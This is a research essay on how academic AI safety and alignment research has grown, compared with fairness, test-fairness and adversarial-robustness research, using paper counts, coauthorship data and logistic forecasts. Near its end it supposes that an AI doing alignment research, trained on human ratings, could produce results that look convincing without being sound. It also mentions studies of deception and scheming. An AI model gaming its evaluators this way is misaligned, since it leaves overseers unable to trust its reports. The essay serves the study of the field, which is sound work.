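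Besides red-teaming, the talks at the 2026 track covered oversight and governance. AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025) lists a collection of worked answers with the errors marked, which researchers can use to test scalable oversight methods. The same session included talks on how to report harms from general-purpose AI and how governments might detect companies splitting up computing jobs to avoid attention. Governance papers make up only about 1% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, so a dedicated track may make room for subjects that general reviewers would find unfamiliar.

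Newer meetings have appeared outside the big conferences. The research organisation FAR AI runs a series of Alignment Workshops. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds an annual conference that, unlike FAccT, attracts many technical safety researchers alongside people who work on ethics and policy. IASEAI also publishes proceedings, and the second volume, published in July 2026, includes Roytburg and Miller's study. These meetings might develop into something like FAccT, but so far they are minor outlets compared with NeurIPS or ICML.

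### Two groups that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller mapped coauthorship in their sample of 6,442 papers to see whether safety and ethics researchers work with each other. They excluded anyone with only one paper, and report that 83% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

Of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers, and 17 were between one of each. If researchers had chosen collaborators without regard to subject, about half of the collaborations would have been between one of each.

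The 83% figure makes the camps look more separate than they are. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, just over half had work that matched keywords from both subjects. The percentages add up only if there are two groups, so the calculation must either leave out these mixed authors or assign each of them to one side. People in any two specialities also tend to write with their own colleagues, and Roytburg and Miller did not test whether safety and ethics are further apart than, say, computer vision and language processing.

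Their other tests found a real but smaller separation. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher through a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between the camps, but the figure was still 53% with random labels, because most research networks depend on a few prolific people for their connections.

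The separation affects what each side notices. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can treat speakers of African American English worse than other users. These are failures of safety methods, but the researchers who found them described the harm as an ethics problem. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. A team that relied only on the safety literature to build a new filter could easily repeat the mistake.

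### How much of the growth is academic

Across all subjects, the eight most common affiliations on ICLR 2026 papers were universities or academies in mainland China and Hong Kong, with Tsinghua University first, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. Safety papers could still come disproportionately from companies, since the best-known safety teams are at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

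The three leading AI laboratories can't have written most of the safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. Of about 2,300 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and mid-2026, 107 had an author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Together these make up about a tenth of the total, or less if some papers had authors from more than one of the three. The share from all companies is higher, because other companies also published safety papers and the search missed some affiliations.

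Most of the recent safety papers at these conferences came from outside the specialist safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had an identifiable link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. By 2026, only about 150 of 954 did. Specialist groups were publishing far more than before, but most of the growth came from elsewhere, presumably from ordinary university groups that had added safety to their interests.

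Results are similar in the Research Almanac, a larger dataset from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) that defines safety much more broadly. Eight of the ten largest producers of safety articles from 2019 to 2024 were universities or academies, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles and Tsinghua with 588. The ten largest companies together contributed to at most 1,800 of roughly 56,000 articles.

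China's output of safety research grew by 365% over those years, compared with 66% for the United States, which still produced more. The growth of academic safety research has therefore been less concentrated in the United States than the early growth of fairness research was. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that safety made up only about 2% of AI articles. The leading conferences seem to have taken up safety research more than the rest of the field.

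Strauss and colleagues counted generative AI papers on safety and reliability, a category that includes bias and privacy, from six American universities and five companies between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these papers, 795 had at least one university author and 383 had at least one company author. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the universities had 438 papers, or 63% of the total, and the companies had 255.

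The academic share of safety research worldwide is probably higher than in this comparison, which includes five of the most important companies but only a handful of universities. The academic share of alignment research may be lower, because the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on bias came mostly from universities.

Company papers also have far more influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received many more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Citations partly reflect fame, and people who use a company's model often cite its paper. But the companies also developed some of the standard training methods, which many academics work on improving or breaking. Companies can therefore decide much of what gets studied even when university researchers write most of the papers.

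There is much less evidence about academic posts. Nobody seems to have counted the professors who work mainly on alignment, or the departments that have tried to hire one. Paper counts are a poor substitute, because a professor of computer vision may supervise a few red-teaming papers and then return to computer vision. Of the researchers Bo and colleagues surveyed, 71% worked in academia, and the average respondent had worked on safety or ethics for only 4.4 years. Most of them came through the IASEAI conference, so they may not be typical, but probably few people with so little time in the field have permanent posts in it.

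Some academics also work for AI companies, as Harvard's Boaz Barak does for OpenAI. Roger Grosse, a professor at the University of Toronto, wrote one of the safety-case documents for Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues note that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories. A department with only one alignment specialist could lose its alignment programme if that person left for another job, though its students' papers would keep appearing for a year or two.

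## What the fairness precedent predicts for alignment

Machine learning academics took up fairness quickly once they had data and a clear problem, and they mostly studied what they could measure. Alignment belongs to the same discipline, so one might expect the same response. The precedent has been a fairly good guide to the topics academics choose, but they have written more alignment papers than it suggested and published them in different places.

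### A forecast from early 2023

Suppose someone had used the history of fairness research to predict academic work on alignment just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| | What happened with fairness | Forecast for alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Years as a niche, then rapid growth after a public dispute in 2016 | Rapid growth soon after a striking public event | Right: AI safety papers rose 3.6-fold in 2024 |
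| Volume | AI ethics at 4.6% of papers after four years | AI safety at about 4.6% in 2026 | Too low: 6.4% in 2025 |
| Topics | Error rates on ready-made datasets | Problems with a ready-made score | Mostly right |
| Venues | A specialist conference at the centre | The same | Wrong: 97% of AI safety papers at mainstream venues |

The volume forecast uses the wider categories because they have the best yearly figures. The narrower categories give a similar result. Alignment's share in 2025 was about as large as fairness's in 2020, or larger, and alignment reached it a year sooner after its own public event.

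The delays before the two fields grew also look similar, but this depends on the starting dates. Formal work on discrimination began in 2008 and stayed small for eight years. Large grants for AI safety began in 2015, eight years before the field's growth took off. Counting from the founding of the first alignment institute, around 2000, would make alignment's delay three times as long.

The topic forecast would have been right about the many papers on attacks, filters and training methods, but it would have missed interpretability, the largest subject in AI safety, which has no standard score comparable to a false positive rate.

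These successes are less impressive than they look, because the forecasts were written with the results already known, and almost any subject that machine learning took up in those years would have grown and acquired benchmarks. The failed forecast about venues is more informative about how the two subjects differ.

FAccT's founders wanted to bring in lawyers and social scientists, whereas academics working on alignment are mostly technical. Mainstream reviewers have accepted their papers, and specialists who wanted somewhere else to discuss their work already had online forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a 2023 post by David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, on why safety researchers outside universities avoided mainstream conferences. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't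 know how to write a machine learning paper.

### Which of fairness's advantages alignment has

Fairness researchers could point to identifiable people whom a risk score had wronged. The failures that most worry alignment researchers have no victims yet, and the harm from current systems is often spread thinly over many users, as when a social media feed promotes whatever gets clicks. In an online debate about how suddenly powerful AI might arrive, one participant expected experiences like this to make people take misalignment seriously. Another replied that companies fix the problems customers notice and have little reason to fix the rest. Training a model on people's ratings teaches it to avoid behaviour that people label as bad, which is not quite the same as avoiding bad behaviour. If that is right, visible failures will attract many more researchers than hidden ones. The small number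 of papers on deception fits this prediction, although deception is also hard to study.

Data is even easier to get for alignment research than it was for fairness research. The COMPAS files covered one county, whereas anyone can download an open model and generate as many answers as they can afford. This increases the number of papers and steers research towards problems that appear in models a university can run. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Companies also update their products without announcing it. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an academic may therefore be unable to repeat last month's experiment.

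Alignment has no formal criterion as simple as equal false positive rates in fairness research. Researchers don't even have a formal definition of a harmful answer, so they often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. They can then report a number, but it's unclear what the number measures. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing. The lack of a definition therefore doesn't reduce the number of papers much, but it makes their results harder to trust.

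Fairness researchers learned from discrimination law which groups to compare. The closest equivalents for alignment are the laws on the most capable models that California and New York passed in 2025, and the published safety frameworks in which AI companies commit to adding safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Silva and Oduro note that these frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control. The frameworks create demand for tests of dangerous abilities, but companies and specialist evaluators have supplied most of these tests so far. Academics had published very few of them at the main conferences by 2025.

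Political sympathy helped fairness research early on. Participants in the same online debate argued that academia and technology companies lean left and that people there feel good about fighting bias. The mostly liberal answers to the FAccT survey are consistent with this. Alignment had a much cooler reception. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had been as suspicious of the subject as they might be of a religious recruiter. She now calls it a "super, super hot topic". Lack of sympathy probably delayed alignment's growth but didn't prevent it. That lack may even help alignment in the long run, since fairness research lost support when the American government changed because it was associated with one side of politics.

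The largest difference is that much alignment research is useful to companies, which need models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them. Fairness research was never as useful to them, and many of the product builders Holstein and colleagues surveyed said their teams gave fairness no priority.

Demand from companies should produce more papers, but companies favour work that improves products. One participant in the debate thought companies would make training on human feedback more efficient without any encouragement, but expected the machine learning community to put off work on scalable oversight, which means supervising models at tasks people find hard to check. The paper counts are consistent with this so far, with more than three times as many papers on alignment training as on scalable oversight.

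On balance, these differences make it more likely that alignment will become a larger academic subject than fairness, and one more closely tied to products. Companies also hire some of the people who would otherwise do the academic work.

### How much academic work is worth

Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that people worried about catastrophic risks were overlooking most of the useful work. Leech was a doctoral student at the time. The argument was that academia is enormous compared with the few organisations dedicated to AI safety, so even a small overlap with their concerns would amount to a lot. The overlap has two parts:

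relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, and CS is the part of that work that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share that is directly about short-term safety, and SL is the part of that work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI.

Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. With a figure of 90,000 and invented values for the other variables (90% for C, 5% for CS, 5% for S and 10% for SL), the relevant share is 0.95%, or 855 people. Leech also assumed that academic work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which reduces the 855 to the equivalent of 171 dedicated researchers. By comparison, Leech knew of 37 people who posted on the main alignment forum and worked on the problem full-time.

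The result depends heavily on SL, the share of short-term safety work that helps with the long-term problem. If SL is only 1%, the 171 falls to 17. Leech acknowledged that SL could be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems.

Critics replying to Leech thought alignment needs people who are trying to solve it. One estimated that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work by value, which implies a discount much larger than 80%. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from roughly two decades, but also two from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone that seemed more important. Another critic said nobody would call animal welfare well studied just because universities employ many zoologists.

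Leech also predicted that academic safety work might eventually outgrow the dedicated organisations. One critic thought industry might take up the subject without academia ever doing so. Leech was right about volume, since most safety papers at the main conferences now come from outside the specialist community. But this doesn't settle the argument about value, because many papers could contribute less than a few good ones.

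The fairness precedent came up in the debate about whether powerful AI would arrive suddenly or gradually. If it arrives gradually, many alignment problems will appear in weaker systems first, and ordinary researchers will work on them. Bias was cited as an encouraging example because it had gone from an obscure concern to one that nearly everyone agreed mattered in about five years. The reply was that bias was an unusually easy cause to adopt, and that agreeing a problem matters is much easier than agreeing what to do about it. Fairness researchers had produced nothing comparable to the standard, legally required methods that engineers use to build safe bridges.

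Academics have published more safety papers since 2023, even though they had less political sympathy for alignment than for fairness. This weakens the argument that alignment research needs such sympathy to grow. However, fairness researchers have published for a decade without agreeing on a standard method for making a risk score fair, and alignment is a less precise problem.

Transformer argues for academic involvement for a different reason, that outsiders are useful critics. Safety researchers often share funders, offices and friends, so mistaken ideas can spread among them unchallenged. The article cites a paper that compares research on scheming in AI models with studies of apes 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. A few sceptical academics who check such claims could contribute more than their number of papers suggests.

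### Does safety research displace ethics research?

Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the claim that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes talent and money away from harms already happening. If this were true of published research, ethics papers should have become scarcer as safety papers multiplied.

Overall, safety papers have not displaced ethics papers. Ethics rose from 4.6% to 6.0% of papers at the ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share also grew, while the share of other subjects fell.

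The argument has more support at the mainstream venues. Ethics papers made up 4.2% of papers there in 2025, which was more than in 2020 but seems to be below the peak. The totals that Silva and Oduro report imply a share of between 4.4% and 5.2% for 2023 and 2024 combined. Ethics therefore lost at most about one percentage point in 2025, when safety was more than three points above its 2023–24 average. Even if all of that lost share went to safety, it would explain less than a third of safety's gain. The number of ethics papers at these venues still rose.

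One year's dip could be the start of a decline or just chance. Paper counts also can't show whether donors or governments have moved money from one subject to the other. But the British government said its renamed AI Security Institute would not focus on bias, so displacement may be more serious in policy than in academic publishing.

### How large the subject might become

Fairness research grew fast and then levelled off as a share of the discipline. A logistic curve describes this kind of growth, which is almost exponential at first and then slows as it approaches a ceiling, K.

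We can estimate the ceiling from any three equally spaced shares a, b and c. On a logistic curve, the gap between 1 divided by the share and 1 divided by the ceiling shrinks by the same factor each year. Therefore

(1/b − 1/K)² = (1/a − 1/K) × (1/c − 1/K)

and solving for K gives

K = [2abc − b²(a + c)] / (ac − b²)

Safety's shares were 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The top of the fraction is 76.8 − 126.4 = −49.6 and the bottom is 9.6 − 16 = −6.4, so the ceiling is 7.75%. Small changes in the 2025 share would change this ceiling a lot.

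| Share in 2025, if 2023 and 2024 stay the same | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 6.4% | 7.75% |
| 7.0% | 9.5% |
| 8.0% | 14% |
| 9.0% | 24% |
| 10.0% | 64% |

The estimate is unstable because the only evidence of a ceiling is how much growth has slowed. Early in the curve, a subject that will level off at 8% looks much like one that will level off at 40%. The formula measures the slowdown as the difference between ac and b², and when that difference is small, a slight error in any share changes the estimate a lot. If the 2025 share were about 10.7%, the difference would be zero and the curve would have no ceiling.

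Errors in the early figures would also change the fitted ceiling. If the language model that sorted the papers had missed 54 safety papers in 2023, the true share that year would be 2.0% and the ceiling would be 10%. A logistic curve can pass exactly through any three points that show growth slowing in roughly this way, so the fit isn't evidence that growth is logistic.

The first estimate, a curve with a ceiling of 7.75%, predicts a share of 7.4% in 2026, but the partial figures for that year, from ICLR and ICML, give a share of 8.3%. The choice of conferences probably doesn't explain the excess, because in 2025 those two and NeurIPS had a slightly lower share than all ten conferences. Using the shares for 2024, 2025 and 2026 gives a ceiling of about 10%, but next year's figures could easily overturn that estimate.

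Safety already makes up a larger share of papers at two of the largest conferences than the fairness precedent would have suggested, since ethics as a whole has stayed between about 5% and 7%.

The number of safety papers is easier to forecast than their share of all papers. The ten conferences grew by an average of 24% a year from 2020 to 2025. If they grow by 20% a year until 2028 and safety papers remain 6.4% of the total, they will accept about 2,230 safety papers that year, compared with 1,282 in 2025. The number would fall only if the conferences stopped growing or researchers lost interest in safety.

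### A fairness literature that faded

Researchers sometimes lose interest in a subject like this, as they did with an earlier kind of fairness research. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes how the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 led researchers to ask whether school and employment tests were biased. Between 1966 and 1976, they developed most of the criteria that computer scientists later reinvented. Nancy Cole proposed the equivalent of equal opportunity in 1973, and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equalized odds in 1976. Richard Darlington had already proved in 1971 that two leading criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group membership. The COMPAS theorems have the same kinds of exception.

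In March 1976 a leading journal devoted an issue to the subject, and research on formal definitions then largely stopped. Researchers had found many definitions but couldn't agree on how to choose between them, because the choice depended on values. Hutchinson and Mitchell also think the work had moved away from the practical needs of politics and the law.

One narrower method, differential item functioning, is still in use. It compares how people of equal ability from different groups do on a single question. Suppose that among students who score 30 out of 40 on a test, 70% of one group and 50% of another get question 12 right. The question may depend on something other than the ability being tested, so the test's designers examine it and perhaps remove it. The method has probably lasted because designers know what to do with the results and don't need a general theory of fairness to use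 it.

Someone who used this case in 2016 to predict the future of fairness research in machine learning would have been right about the topics, including the incompatibility results, but would have underestimated how long the field would last. Ten years after the COMPAS story, FAccT received a record number of submissions. A single precedent from a related field can therefore be a good guide to what researchers will study but a poor guide to whether the field will survive.

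The test-fairness case suggests that academics may be interested in general definitions of aligned behaviour for a while and then be disappointed by them, while modest tools that developers can use will last. Alignment research is less likely than test-fairness research to fade altogether, because companies will keep wanting controllable products.

### A decade of work on adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is probably a closer comparison than fairness for the technical side of alignment. Researchers took up the problem of defending image classifiers in the early 2010s, and it was clearly defined. An attacker could change each pixel of an image by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, and researchers scored a defense by the classifier's accuracy on the altered images.

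Researchers then proposed many defences, but Schwinn and colleagues report that later tests found most of them flawed, often by using attacks that already existed when the defence was published. The defences' developers had improved their benchmark scores without trying hard enough to break their own methods. Rando and colleagues say that even the simple version of the problem remains largely unsolved, and that the versions for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. For example, automated attacks reliably found the worst cases for image classifiers, but skilled people were still better than automated attacks at breaking language models when the paper appeared in 2025.

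Robustness research made slow progress even though it had a clear definition, free data and many capable researchers. A large academic literature on alignment could fail in the same way.

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to break the problem into simpler parts that they can measure, such as one kind of harm at a time, and to use open models so that others can repeat the work. This advice addresses a fault of robustness researchers, who often measured the right thing carelessly. Fairness researchers had a different fault. Critics said they concentrated too much on what they could measure, and their numbers, though correct, were often poor guides to what happened to defendants. Alignment research could suffer from both problems, and better benchmarks would fix only the careless measurement.

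### How other fields became established

Luke Muehlhauser studied several young fields for Open Philanthropy and found that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often worked (*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, 2017). American bioethics, for example, grew with perhaps $10–20 million of early funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, so philosophers and theologians became the experts and wrote the textbooks. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in the subject, but 84% required one by 1984.

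Specialist alignment organisations had a similar opportunity while academics ignored the subject, and they wrote some of its early research agendas and courses. Unlike doctors in the 1960s, machine learning academics have now entered the field in large numbers, so the specialists may lose their influence.

Muehlhauser also describes two fields that stalled. Advocates of cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, courted publicity before doing much science and dismissed the work of neighbouring researchers. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom, did much the same. Established scientists responded by keeping both groups out. Alignment had a similar start, with popular writing and plenty of academic suspicion, but it grew.

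A study of ten technology fields by Snodin and Kinniment (2021) suggests a reason. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and researchers without relying on a particular small group. Eight of the ten had reached that point, taking between 5 and 63 years, with a median of 18. The other two, one of them a form of molecular nanotechnology, had both faced opposition from mainstream scientists and lacked prototypes. Alignment faced opposition too, but researchers were eventually able to experiment on language models.

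If alignment research began around 2000, it took about 24 years to become common at the main conferences, which is slow but not unusual by this standard. The comparison is loose because Snodin and Kinniment chose fields they knew or could easily learn about, all of which aimed to build a technology. Alignment also only partly meets their definition, because it has many unaffiliated researchers but still relies on a few donors for much of its dedicated funding.

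### What a delay would cost

Academic work on alignment has grown quickly, but academics may take longer to correct its direction. Fairness researchers took about five years to widen their range of topics. Alignment papers became common in 2024, so a similar correction might come around 2029. Training new researchers takes about as long, since a student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2026 will probably finish in 2031 or 2032.

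Whether this is too slow depends on when AI becomes much more capable. Leech accepted that someone who expects very advanced AI soon should not spend the remaining time building an academic field. Someone who expects it in a century can believe that universities are very inefficient and still expect them to contribute a lot. Many safety researchers now expect it within a decade. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the three months a fast conference takes is a long time in this work.

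If AI systems can replace leading human researchers by 2030, most of today's new doctoral students will finish too late to affect how developers align those systems. Academics who are already trained would then matter most, and they could help most by moving to neglected problems now. If this happens in 2040 instead, universities have time to train another generation and to repeat the correction that fairness research went through.

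AI is also doing more of the research, which could shorten some of these delays. It can most easily take over work with a clear score, such as running an attack on a hundred models or testing variations of a filter. Academics already favour these problems, so automation may first add more papers on them and worsen the balance of topics. Automation could also help with the main failure of robustness research, because a reviewer could ask an AI system to try to break a new defence before accepting the paper.

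People would still have to decide whether a test measures what they care about. This becomes harder if the AI doing the research has learned from human ratings to produce results that look convincing. Checking its alignment studies would require readers who can spot subtle flaws, and a field that has grown mainly through short projects may not have trained many of them.
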